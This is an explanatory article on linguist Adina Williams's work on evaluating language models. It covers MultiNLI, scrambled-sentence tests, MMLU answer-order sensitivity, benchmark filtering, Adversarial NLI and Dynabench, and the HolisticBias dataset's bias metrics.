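# Adina Williams on measuring bias and robustly evaluating language models

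## Why Williams distrusts scores on fixed benchmarks

Adina Williams is a linguist who builds tests for language models and studies what the test scores mean. She holds a doctorate in linguistics from New York University, where she studied how the brain processes syntax and meaning. In 2017 she and two NYU colleagues released MultiNLI, a large dataset for testing language understanding. According to her undated staff page, Meta AI's *Adina Williams*, she joined Facebook AI Research in New York, now Meta's Fundamental AI Research team (FAIR), in October 2018. The newest publication listed there is from June 2024. Underline's *Adina Williams*, a conference speaker biography with a 2025 copyright line, also places her at FAIR. Neither page confirms that she still works there in late 2026.

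Williams does nearly all her research with others, including Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, where people write test items to fool a current model, and HolisticBias, a dataset for measuring how differently models treat groups of people. The main record of her own opinions is *Podcast episode*, a long interview that Potts and Alic (2022) conducted in April 2022 for a university course on language processing. She told them that testing a neural network has much in common with neuroscience, because in both cases a researcher gives inputs to a black box and tries to work out from the outputs what happens inside. She said she carried over the habit of designing experiments well and looking for confounders, meaning other explanations of the same result.

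### What the tests contain

A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The makers of a dataset usually divide it into a training set that models learn from, a development set for checks along the way, and a test set for the final score. Most benchmarks are static, meaning their items stay the same after release. A benchmark reaches saturation when models score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

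MultiNLI tests natural language inference (NLI). The model receives a context, which most papers call the premise, and a second sentence called the hypothesis. It labels the pair entailment if the context makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the context makes it false, and neutral otherwise. In one item from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), the context is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The correct label is neutral. A lacto-vegetarian eats dairy but no meat, so the hypothesis could well be true, but the speaker might drink milk and dislike cheese. With the same context, "I don't eat beef" would be an entailment and "I eat beef every day" a contradiction.

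People disagreed even about this short item. One of the four workers who rechecked it chose entailment. Williams is interested in such disagreements. In the interview, she mentioned that people disagree about whether a barbecue is a machine, and said she would like to separate deep disagreements from ambiguities that a better context could remove.

To build the dataset, Williams and colleagues took sentences from ten kinds of English text, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. A paid worker read each sentence and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. In all, 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs. Four more workers then labelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five labels became the official answer. All five agreed on 58.2% of these pairs, and on 1.8% no label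 received three votes. Only five of the ten kinds of text appear in the training set, so half of the test measures how well a model performs on unfamiliar kinds of text.

One of the best models of 2017 scored 72.2% on MultiNLI, against 86.7% on the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), an older dataset whose contexts are all photo captions. Models soon came close to human accuracy on MultiNLI. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reports 90.6% for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, alongside an earlier estimate of about 92% for people.

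Some of that progress may have little to do with inference. Workers who must write hundreds of false sentences fall into habits that a model can learn. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) introduced the term "annotation artifacts" for these accidental patterns, which let a model guess the answer without doing the task. In one SNLI item, the context describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker wrote a contradiction by saying she is "not taking money" for them. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, such as providing for her family. A simple text classifier could predict the labels well without seeing the contexts. SNLI still contains these artifacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that read only SNLI hypotheses relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as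 its main cues for contradiction.

Williams still values NLI, for a reason that comes from philosophy. Logicians have long studied propositions and what follows from them, and she called NLI the closest thing to that study that untrained people can do reasonably well. She considered it one of the best-grounded tasks in the field, though she allowed that this might be more an aesthetic preference than a conclusive argument. Potts shares the preference but pointed out that NLI is not a very natural task, because people need training to label NLI pairs, whereas anyone can ask and answer a question. A colleague of Williams had held that NLI and question answering are the same task. Williams thought that treating them as one loses something about NLI, but she did not say what.

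### Open and closed test sets

Benchmark makers also have to decide who may see the answers. MultiNLI's makers published its test sentences without labels, so anyone who wants a score must upload predictions to the competition site Kaggle. Williams said in 2022 that with a closed test set like this, one can be very sure which model is better, because nobody can tune a system to the answers. Most researchers avoided the trouble of uploading and instead reported scores on the development set, whose labels are public.

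Adversarial NLI released its test labels partly for that reason. Some of the team also felt that keeping the labels secret meant treating their colleagues as likely cheats. Williams later found another advantage, which is that anyone can automatically alter the items in an open test set and see how the scores change, whereas only MultiNLI's makers can do this with its test set. She called these hard trade-offs and said that she had no very strong opinion, and that on each dataset she had gone along with whoever in the group had the strongest one.

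The ability to alter items is important to her case because, in two of the studies that follow, researchers altered a known test and scored the models again. Many other researchers share her doubts. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), a group from several AI companies and universities, wrote in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that common static benchmarks "face validity challenges", meaning that they may not measure what they are supposed to. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) sorted the complaints about evaluation in 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024 into 22 kinds, and concluded that many current criticisms of language model testing repeat older ones.

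### Right labels for scrambled sentences

A model can give the correct label for the wrong reasons. Sinha and colleagues, with Williams as senior author, tested how much NLI models depend on grammar by shuffling the words of both sentences in each pair so that no word kept its original place. They made 100 scrambled versions of every pair, left out very short sentences, and counted how often a model still gave the label that was correct for the original. RoBERTa correctly labelled the MultiNLI hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" as entailed by its context, and it gave the same label when the hypothesis was "bars restaurants are There and to close boats" and the context was also scrambled.

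The study's best-known result is that, for 98.7% of MultiNLI development pairs, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 scrambles. This is less damning than it sounds because the measure is very lenient. A program that picked among three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, and the paper notes that the figure approaches 100% as the number of scrambles grows. Williams made a similar point in 2022 about the image generator DALL-E 2, saying that one good picture in ten is surprising but is not reliable success.

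The study's stronger evidence comes from the pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly in normal order. It also labelled an average of 70.7% of their scrambled versions correctly, where guessing would give about 33%. The model assigned these labels high probability, so it was not guessing. The effect also appeared in older kinds of neural network and in a Chinese dataset.

Whether this is a fault depends on what a good reader should do with a scrambled sentence. The paper adopts a theory of meaning in which understanding a sentence is knowing the conditions under which it would be true. A jumble of words has no such conditions, so nothing follows from it, and a sensible model might answer "neutral" every time. A model that struggled as people do might spread its answers evenly. RoBERTa behaved more like a system that ignores word order, though not exactly like one. More charitably, the model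 may be rebuilding the sentence from its words. The paper partly supports this reading, since the model accepted more scrambled sentences when words had the kinds of neighbour they usually have.

Two experts in NLI labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because the team had selected pairs it got right. The experts' scores show that people find the scrambled pairs hard to label, but they don't fairly compare people with the model.

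As an attempted remedy, the team retrained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled text. The share of MultiNLI pairs with at least one accepted scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, which is about what a model would get by giving every scramble the same label. Accuracy on the normal items barely changed, from 90.5% to 90.8%. Nobody could have learned from these nearly identical benchmark scores that the two models treated scrambled text so differently. That seems to be better evidence against relying on one score than the 98.7% is.

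### Tests that disagree, and scores that depend on luck

If a score measures an ability, different tests of that ability should rank models in roughly the same order. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared how 18 tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, ranked six kinds of model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings from different tests had an average agreement of only 0.22, compared with 0.76 when the researchers repeated a test with newly trained copies of the same models.

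Scores can also depend on the format of the questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which public leaderboards have used widely to rank models, is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, including Williams, reasoned that someone who knows an answer should pick it whether it is labeled A or C. They tested ten openly available models on the original exam and on two versions in which they kept the letters in place but shuffled the answers. For each shuffled version, a model earned credit for a question only if it answered correctly in both the original and the shuffled order. The final score is the average over the two shuffles.

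All ten models scored lower this way. The relative drop ranged from 6.2% for the best model, Llama-3-70B-instruct, to 27.2% for Falcon-40B-instruct. The drops were larger on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, from 10.5% to 42.9%.

However, scores under this rule can only fall or stay level, and some of the fall is bound to be luck. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With four options, it will guess right once for every three wrong guesses, and it will lose three quarters of those lucky hits when the order changes. Its score should then fall by a quarter of the share of questions it originally got wrong. The table compares this estimate with the results of Gupta and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their original scores and does not appear in their paper.

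| Model | Original score (%) | Right in both orders (%) | Fall (points) | Fall from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 59.3 | 46.5 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-7B-instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 13.7 | 12.1 |

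This check is rough, because real models do not always either know the answer or guess blindly, but it suggests that lucky guesses account for most of the fall, and for nearly all of it in the two Llama-3 models in the table. That fits the paper's purpose, since the team designed the measure to remove answers that are right by chance. For some models, the remaining two to four points do seem to reflect real sensitivity to order. One possible cause is that more than 95% of the original questions listed their answers in a logical sequence, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, which shuffling destroys. Advice on writing exams for people also recommends a logical sequence, because a random one can make questions needlessly hard for weaker students.

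Only two of the ten models swapped places in the ranking, both of them versions of Mixtral that had started 0.2 points apart. The ordinary scores would therefore almost always have shown correctly which of two models was better, but Falcon's score of 54.7% greatly overstated the share of answers it knew.

### Repairing an old test

Some items tell researchers nothing about the differences between models, because every model gets them right, or has seen the answer in training, or has already answered a near copy. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), also led by Vipul Gupta with Williams as a co-author, describes a way of removing such items automatically. After deleting exact duplicates and subsets that differ sharply in form from the rest, the team applied three filters, with seven strong open models from different organisations as judges for two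 of them:

- An item is easy if all seven models answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence. The team kept a random tenth of these items, so that later researchers could check that new models still get them right.
- An item counts as leaked if all seven models pick the right answer, again with more than 80% confidence, when they see the options without the question.
- Items are redundant if their texts lie very close together in an embedding, a representation that turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure similarity. The team removed half of each such cluster at random.

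The leak test is indirect, because a model that picks the right option without the question may have memorised the item or may have inferred the answer from the wording of the options. The filter catches both cases without distinguishing between them.

The team tried the method on three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, ARC (a set of science questions) and CommonsenseQA. It removed 68.9% of ARC, 43.0% of MMLU and 34.3% of CommonsenseQA, an average of about 48%. Most of the removed items were easy. Easy items made up 64.4% of ARC, while the leak filter caught 3.5% of ARC, 4.4% of MMLU and nothing in CommonsenseQA. Even in ARC's "Challenge" portion, which developers often report scores on because they take it to be the hard part, 55.1% of items were easy for all seven models. In MMLU, the filters removed 73% of high school government and politics but 4% of abstract algebra.

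Removing the easy items widened the gaps between models. The first and sixth models in the team's comparison were 2.3 points apart on the full ARC (93.9% and 91.6%) and 6.8 points apart on the filtered version (83.0% and 76.2%). The order of the 29 tested models stayed nearly the same on all three benchmarks, with rank correlations above 0.95.

The team also compared the scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A closer match would suggest that the shortened tests reflect what people prefer. The correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 for ARC and from 0.764 to 0.776 for MMLU, but fell from 0.666 to 0.660 for CommonsenseQA. The paper's general claim of a closer match therefore depends mostly on the ARC result.

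The paper concludes from the lower scores that these benchmarks are not yet saturated. This conclusion needs some caution, because removing the questions that strong models answer correctly will lower their scores on any test. A shortened test may also contain a larger share of items whose official answer is wrong, and the team tried to filter these out but did not succeed. Still, the shortened tests show wider gaps between models, which counts against distrusting all fixed benchmarks. If a program can discard half of an old benchmark's questions, and the rest separate models better and cost half as much to run, the benchmark was worth keeping. The team proposed repeating the process as models improve, so the test would not stay strictly fixed. Filtering does not address the problem that the scrambled sentences exposed, where a model reaches the right label in a way nobody intended.

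### What counts as human-like

This last problem is close to the centre of Williams's own scepticism. She recalled in the 2022 interview that when MultiNLI was approaching saturation, she "wasn't comfortable" saying that models did NLI in a fully human-like way. As of April 2022 she still thought they were "not quite at human-like levels", whatever the benchmarks indicated. She also told Potts and Alic, "I worry that we're really squishy about these terms when it helps". Nobody had settled what a model would have to do to count as human-like, so two people could disagree about whether models were already there on the same evidence. She returned to evaluation in December 2023 with an invited talk at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Underline's *Evaluation after the LLM boom* (2023) gives the talk's subtitle as "frustrations, fallacies, and the future".

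In 2022 she also offered to bet that the methods of the time would not lead to full human-level intelligence, though she said she might just be a sceptic. Part of her reason was that people speak because they want to convey something, while the models then only produced likely continuations.

In that interview, Williams was talking about models like RoBERTa and GPT-3. By late 2026, models could finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. The bet looks much weaker now, at least if intelligence means what a system can accomplish. Her doubt about human-likeness is harder to assess, because a model could outperform people at a task and still do it quite differently from them, as RoBERTa did in the scrambled boat example.

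## Adversarial NLI and Dynabench: tests written to fool a current model

When MultiNLI was approaching saturation, Williams and several colleagues paid people to write test items that a strong current model would get wrong. They then trained a new model on those items and asked people to fool that one. Researchers call this dynamic adversarial data collection. Williams told Potts and Alic that the project grew out of Yixin Nie's internship at Facebook and earlier "build it, break it" challenges, in which some people build a language system and others try to break it. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) released the resulting dataset, collected in three rounds, along with an analysis.

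### One round, step by step

A writer on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, received a context of several sentences and a target label, such as entailment, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model immediately labelled the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave each of the three labels. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it chose a different label, the writer explained why the model had probably failed, and two other people checked the pair. The team kept the pair if both agreed with the writer, and asked a third person to break the tie if they disagreed. Writers earned a bonus for each pair that fooled the model and was confirmed.

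In one item from the first round, the context is a short biography of Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, which mentions his assassination. The target label was entailment, and the writer submitted "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia". The model chose neutral. The writer explained that an assassination requires another person and that the model had probably not recognised the phrase "laid waste". Both checkers agreed that the label was entailment. But English speakers usually lay waste to cities or crops, not people, so the odd wording may have caused the error as much as the inference did. Writers who are paid to fool a model have a reason to use such phrasing.

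At the end of each round, the team set aside development and test sets made up entirely of confirmed model errors. The training set also included pairs that the model had labelled correctly, which nobody had checked. The team then trained a stronger model on the old and new data, and the writers tried to fool it in the next round.

### What three rounds produced

In the first round, writers tried to fool BERT, a 2018 language model that the team had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds, they wrote against a group of RoBERTa models. The system picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit a single model's quirks. The contexts in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia. The third round added news, fiction, how-to guides, and transcripts of court cases and presidential debates. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples in total.

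| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Apparent model errors, before checking (%) | 29.68 | 16.59 | 17.47 |
| Verified error rate (%) | 18.33 | 8.07 | 8.60 |
| Tries, mean / median | 3.4 / 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 6.4 / 4 |
| Test score of RoBERTa trained on everything (%) | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Test score of RoBERTa shown only hypotheses (%) | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

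The verified error rate is the share of written examples that the model got wrong and other people confirmed were correctly labelled. It fell by more than half after the first round. The slight rise in round three comes from the new kinds of text, since the rate for Wikipedia contexts alone fell further, to 6.92%. Some of the overall fall, and some of the rise in mean tries, may be due to the higher limit on attempts, because a writer who kept failing to fool the model could now fail ten times instead of five. But the median number of tries also doubled, which the higher limit does not easily explain, so the later models were probably harder to fool.

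When other people checked the apparent model errors, they confirmed 62% in the first round but only about half in the second and third. They labelled the rest differently from the writers. If models keep improving and writers do not, a growing share of apparent model errors should turn out to be mistakes by the writers.

### Why the context seemed to help so little

A model that sees only the hypothesis, without the context, cannot be doing inference, so researchers use its score to measure annotation artifacts. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 91.0% with the contexts and 60.2% without them. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the contexts added only 2.6 and 1.6 points. Those rounds have 1,000 and 1,200 test items, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

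Nie and colleagues concluded that the items were so difficult that the best models of the time could do no better than guess from the hypothesis alone. They also considered whether the training data might be bad, so they trained RoBERTa only on Adversarial NLI. It scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about as well as BERT did after training on almost six times as many examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa had evidently learned a good deal about inference from the Adversarial NLI data.

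The hypothesis-only model got more than half of the items wrong, so the small gap does not mean that they can be answered without their contexts. Nor does the gap show that RoBERTa ignored the contexts. The team had selected these items because a RoBERTa model that read the context had chosen the wrong label. Before training on the third round, RoBERTa scored 20.4% on that round's test, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Its usual way of using context led to wrong answers on these items, and further training only raised its score to about the level of the hypothesis-only model.

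The new items also contained artifacts. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29.4% and 33.1% on them, no better than guessing, so the cues it had learned from those datasets no longer worked. After training on the new data, it scored between 42.8% and 49.7%, which means that the writers had introduced new cues.

Some of these may have been personal habits. The team kept certain writers' work out of the training data, and RoBERTa scored 49.7% on those writers' test items, compared with 53.7% on the whole test. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible. But models not trained on Adversarial NLI showed no such drop, so the trained ones may have learned something about how particular people write.

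### Which inferences fooled the models

For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), Williams, Thrush and Kiela had a linguist hand-code all 3,200 development items for 40 types of reasoning. The linguist recorded a type only if a person would need it to reach the right label, and an item could have several. The work took several hundred hours. A second expert coded 200 items and agreed with the linguist on 92% of decisions about the broad categories and 75% of those about the finer ones.

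The most common category in every round was reasoning from outside facts or from what is plausible, which rose from 58.4% of items in the first round to 63.9% in the third. Numerical reasoning fell from 40.8% to 38.5% and then to 20.3%. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop in round two may have happened because the models had learned to handle numbers and the writers had moved on to other weaknesses. The large drop in round three probably has more to do with the new kinds of text. Numerical reasoning appeared in 39.7% of all Wikipedia items but only 3.5% of fiction items. The Wikipedia average could be that high only if numerical reasoning also appeared in close to 40% of the third round's Wikipedia items.

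The models did worst on items that required working out which person or thing a word referred to. The next hardest were items that required outside knowledge and those in a category called "tricky", which includes wordplay, rearranged syntax and unstated implications. One item that needed several of these skills has a context about the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The model predicted contradiction, but the correct label in 2019 was entailment, because the 1978 film was 41 years old and the remake was 15. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that answers correctly for the current date could be marked wrong. Once released, the items from an adversarial round become a static benchmark and can go out of date like any other.

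### From one dataset to a platform

Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020 to make this procedure available for many tasks. Researchers put current models on a website where paid workers, linguists or volunteers could try to fool them and see the results almost immediately. Williams led its development with Douwe Kiela, a colleague at Facebook. The launch post, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), carries Williams's byline and compares the method to an oral exam, where a student who has memorised many facts still has to answer unexpected questions. It also makes the strong claim that the process "cannot saturate".

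Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, with Williams as last author, described the platform's first four tasks:

- For NLI, the team began a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, with two different kinds of model as opponents.
- In question answering, workers wrote questions that a passage from Wikipedia answered. They succeeded if the model picked out a sufficiently different stretch of text.
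- In sentiment analysis, the model had to decide whether a text was positive, negative or neutral. Workers wrote more varied examples when they edited a sentence from a real review than when they started from nothing.
- For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. The analysts also made small edits that changed a text from hateful to harmless or the reverse.

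The verified error rates ranged from 33.24% for NLI to 43.90% for hate speech, which Kiela and colleagues took as clear evidence that language processing was far from solved. The NLI figure calls for caution because all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 examples listed for the task appear to come from the three original rounds, whose combined verified error rate was 9.52%. The higher figure must have been calculated differently or cover only some of the data.

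Kiela and colleagues also responded to several objections. One was that people who try to fool models write unnatural text. They acknowledged the risk and recommended mixing adversarial data with ordinary data, because an earlier question-answering study had found that models trained only on adversarial questions did worse on ordinary ones, while models trained on both did not. Another was that progress could go in circles, with each new model forgetting what its predecessor had learned. They proposed testing models on every past round and on good static benchmarks. A third was that results on a changing test are hard to compare. They pointed out that researchers already cope with this in annual machine translation contests, which change their test sets. They had no real answer to the objection that nobody can select test items against models that do not exist yet, and could only hope that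 a varied group of current models would be a good enough substitute.

Cost was also a concern. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MultiNLI and $0.50 for SNLI. Kiela and colleagues argued that this could be good value if the benchmark lasted longer, but they expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool. This makes the launch post's claim about saturation look too strong, since a team can start another round only while it can find and afford people who can still fool the model.

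### Different without being better

The most serious objection came from Samuel Bowman, who had created MultiNLI with Williams, and George Dahl of Google. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), they agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken but argued that choosing items because current models fail on them "only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure".

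They argued that a test containing only items one model got wrong leaves out the skills that model had already mastered, so a later model could lack those skills without anyone noticing. They also thought the method would reward the wrong kind of research. Suppose a test consists of model A's errors, and model B makes just as many errors on language in general, but different ones. B will easily beat A, because the test leaves out the items that only B would fail. A researcher could therefore reach the top of the leaderboard with a model that is different from A but no better.

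The results of Nie and colleagues contain an example of this. They trained RoBERTa and XLNet, another 2019 language model, on the same data. RoBERTa scored higher on MultiNLI (91.0% to 89.6%) and on the first round of Adversarial NLI (73.8% to 67.6%), where BERT had been the opponent. XLNet scored higher on the second round (50.7% to 48.9%) and the third (48.3% to 44.4%), where RoBERTa had been the opponent. Anyone who looked only at the later rounds would have concluded that XLNet was better at inference.

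Bowman and Dahl wanted researchers to keep static benchmarks but make them larger or harder and check the labels more carefully. That would be expensive too. They calculated that it takes about a hundred times as many test items to distinguish 98% accuracy from 98.1% as to distinguish 80% from 81%, and that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

The Dynabench side's answer was to use several kinds of model as opponents, so that a new model could not score better merely by avoiding one model's mistakes. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a test built from the failures of five models still favours a sixth. Bowman later narrowed his objection, telling Potts in February 2023 that he objected to collecting items that fool one model and then publishing them as a fixed test for other models. He thought that trying to break a model by hand was extremely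 valuable, and he liked the verified error rate as a measure.

This distinction seems right, because the verified error rate counts everything people wrote to fool the model, including their failed attempts, whereas the published test set contains only the successes. But the rate also depends on how skilled the writers are, what the website shows them and how many tries they get. Kiela and colleagues themselves warned against comparing it across tasks.

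### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Bowman and Dahl had also worried that adversarial collection would make datasets less diverse. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this by running the procedure for 20 rounds, far more than anyone had before. To make that feasible, they used only ten contexts, all paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books. They also reduced the labels to two, entailed or not entailed.

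Three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 hypotheses. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the team updated after every round. The team trained RoBERTa on each group's data and tested it on about 1,000 items that NLI researchers had written about the same ten paragraphs, without any model to fool. This avoids the selection problem that Bowman and Dahl described, because nobody chose the test items for defeating a particular model.

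After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other model, while people averaged 93.2%. Ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds, however. The adversarial examples took longer to write and check, which made each one about twice as expensive, but Wallace and colleagues still found them better value.

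The results did not support the worry about diversity. The third group used more distinct words and word pairs than the first, wrote more complex sentences and repeated each other less. Their data also had fewer artifacts. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on it, compared with 75.4% on the first group's data. In round 20, a writer who saw no model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A writer facing the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. A reader has to work this out from the paragraph, and the model got it wrong.

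It is less certain how far the result extends. When the team trained ALBERT, a different model, on the same data, the advantage shrank to about 16% fewer errors. On two outside tests with new contexts, one of them from MultiNLI, training on any of the three datasets made little difference. The study gives good evidence that many adversarial rounds teach a model more about a small set of familiar paragraphs, but no evidence that they improve its inference in general. The study was also about training data, so it does not address Bowman and Dahl's main objection, which was about tests.

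### The wait for the next benchmark

Williams also hoped that Dynabench would change the pace of research. In the 2022 interview with Potts and Alic, she said researchers usually work on a benchmark until it saturates and then take a year to build a new one. She argued that there would be no such gap if people never stopped collecting data. She did not think the writers always had to be adversaries, and mentioned experiments in which one model suggests a question, a person improves it, and a second model tries to answer it.

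She also said that Dynabench would move by the end of that month to MLCommons, a nonprofit that Meta and other companies fund, so that people at any company or university could use it without one company's restrictions. Around the same time, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) released software, described in *Dynatask*, that sets up a new task from a short configuration file. Setting up each task had previously taken months of programming. By then the platform had 24 tasks and 559,229 examples from 5,595 workers. Not all of the tasks used the adversarial method; the organisers of one large translation contest, for example, used Dynabench only to upload and score models. An undated MLCommons page gives Dynabench as an example of a platform for adversarial data collection, but it does not show whether anyone still uses it in late 2026.

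The fourth round of Adversarial NLI is a fair test of whether the wait disappeared. Kiela and colleagues wrote that collection began when Dynabench launched in September 2020. In April 2022 Williams said that Nie was still working on the round and, she hoped, would soon be able to share it. By then the round had taken more than a year and a half, longer than the wait she wanted to end.

The original rounds lasted longer than most benchmarks of their time. Models had saturated GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, in about a year. Williams said in 2022 that after three years, scores on Adversarial NLI were still in the "high seventies-ish". She did not say whether she meant one round or all three. RoBERTa had already scored 73.8% on the first round in 2019 but only 53.7% overall, so her figure could reflect a small improvement or a large one. It also predates today's leading models, so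 it does not show how they would score. Interest in the task had begun to shift by February 2023, when Bowman told Potts that he was comfortable with NLI no longer being central to judging how well language models understand meaning.

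## HolisticBias: how the dataset measures differences between groups

HolisticBias is a collection of 459,758 short sentences that researchers use to test a model for social bias, that is, whether it treats some people differently from others. Williams and four colleagues at Meta released it in May 2022. Each sentence mentions a person or a group, such as a disabled parent. A program assembled the sentences from lists of words, whereas people wrote each Adversarial NLI item by hand to fool a particular model.

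### A definition that includes harmless differences

*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022), on which Williams is the last author, defines bias as any difference between demographic groups in what a model produces, whether harmful or benign. Earlier datasets covered few groups and usually came with preset tests, so researchers could find only the kinds of bias that the datasets' makers had expected. The team chose a broad definition because they wanted to find unexpected differences too, and they couldn't know in advance whether those would be harmful.

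The user of the dataset therefore has to decide which differences matter. If a chatbot asks a grandmother about her grandchildren and a veteran about the army, it treats them differently but harms neither. If it commiserates with everyone who mentions a disability, many of them will find that demeaning. HolisticBias counts both patterns as bias. Smith and colleagues do not claim that a difference is in itself a harm, but most people take "bias" to mean wrongdoing, so a score published without the definition is easy to misread. A low score can also mislead, because a chatbot that insulted everyone equally would score zero.

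Some researchers now want models to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. *DART* (2026), which studies how to keep such "difference-aware" models from becoming more harmful, included 192 HolisticBias prompts in its tests.

### Building a sentence

The team first brainstormed descriptors, which are words or phrases that mark a person's identity, such as "Deaf" or "working-class". They sorted these into 13 demographic categories, including ability, age, body type, nationality, religion and socioeconomic class. Next they used a program to find similar words. More than two dozen contributors then reviewed the list and suggested additions. Many belonged to the groups concerned, and others were experts in fields such as civil rights.

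The resulting list has 594 descriptors. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022), which carries Williams's byline, explains that such a long list lets researchers detect more specific biases. With only a broad term like "Asian", they could learn whether a model was biased against Asian people in general but not against Japanese people in particular. The post also says that the list uses terms people choose for themselves, but the list includes some that few would choose, such as "trailer trash".

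A template is a sentence with a slot for a description of a person. The program combines the template "I am a [noun phrase]", the noun "parent" and the descriptor "disabled" to produce "I am a disabled parent." It can then change only "disabled" to "wealthy", so any change in the model's behaviour must come from that word. The team also included invented, English-sounding words such as "blicket" as a baseline for how a model responds to an unfamiliar descriptor.

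Multiplying the dataset's 26 templates, 30 nouns and 594 descriptors gives 463,320 sentences, close to the actual total. The dataset therefore covers a very broad range of people with a very narrow range of statements.

### Three measurements

The first measurement, Likelihood Bias, uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. A model that gave every word in a sentence a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20 on it. The team uses a Mann-Whitney test to compare the perplexities of sentences containing one descriptor with those of sentences containing another on the same axis. The test ranks all the values together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher than chance would explain. Likelihood Bias is the share of descriptor pairs on the axis whose perplexities differ significantly.

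Ten descriptors on an axis would form 45 pairs. If 35 of those pairs differed, the Likelihood Bias would be 35/45, or 78%. This figure doesn't measure the size of the differences, and with enough sentences even a tiny difference will be statistically significant.

Perplexity also depends on how common a word is, which may have little to do with how a model treats the people the word describes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, found an extreme case in RedditBias, a dataset of real online comments. The average perplexities of texts containing "jew" and texts containing "jews" differed by about 2,400. The texts differed in other words too, but both terms refer to the same group, so the gap is hard to interpret as a preference for one group over another.

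The second measurement, Full Gen Bias, deals with what a chatbot writes back. The team gives it the test sentences as opening remarks and runs each reply through a classifier that estimates the probability of more than 200 styles, such as sympathetic or curious. For each template *t*, descriptor *d* and style *s*, they take the average probability of that style across the replies, which can be written m(t, d, s). Then:

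Full Gen Bias = (1/T) × Σₜ Σₛ [variance of m(t, d, s) across descriptors *d*]

T is the number of templates. The team calculates how much each style varies across descriptors, adds these values together for all the styles, and averages the totals over the templates.

In an invented case with one template, one style and three descriptors, suppose the average probabilities of sympathy are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3, or 0.02. If all three averages were 0.4, the chatbot would be more sympathetic overall, but the variance would be zero. The formula cannot give a result above 1, so the published scores, which run from about 3 to 9, have evidently been scaled up.

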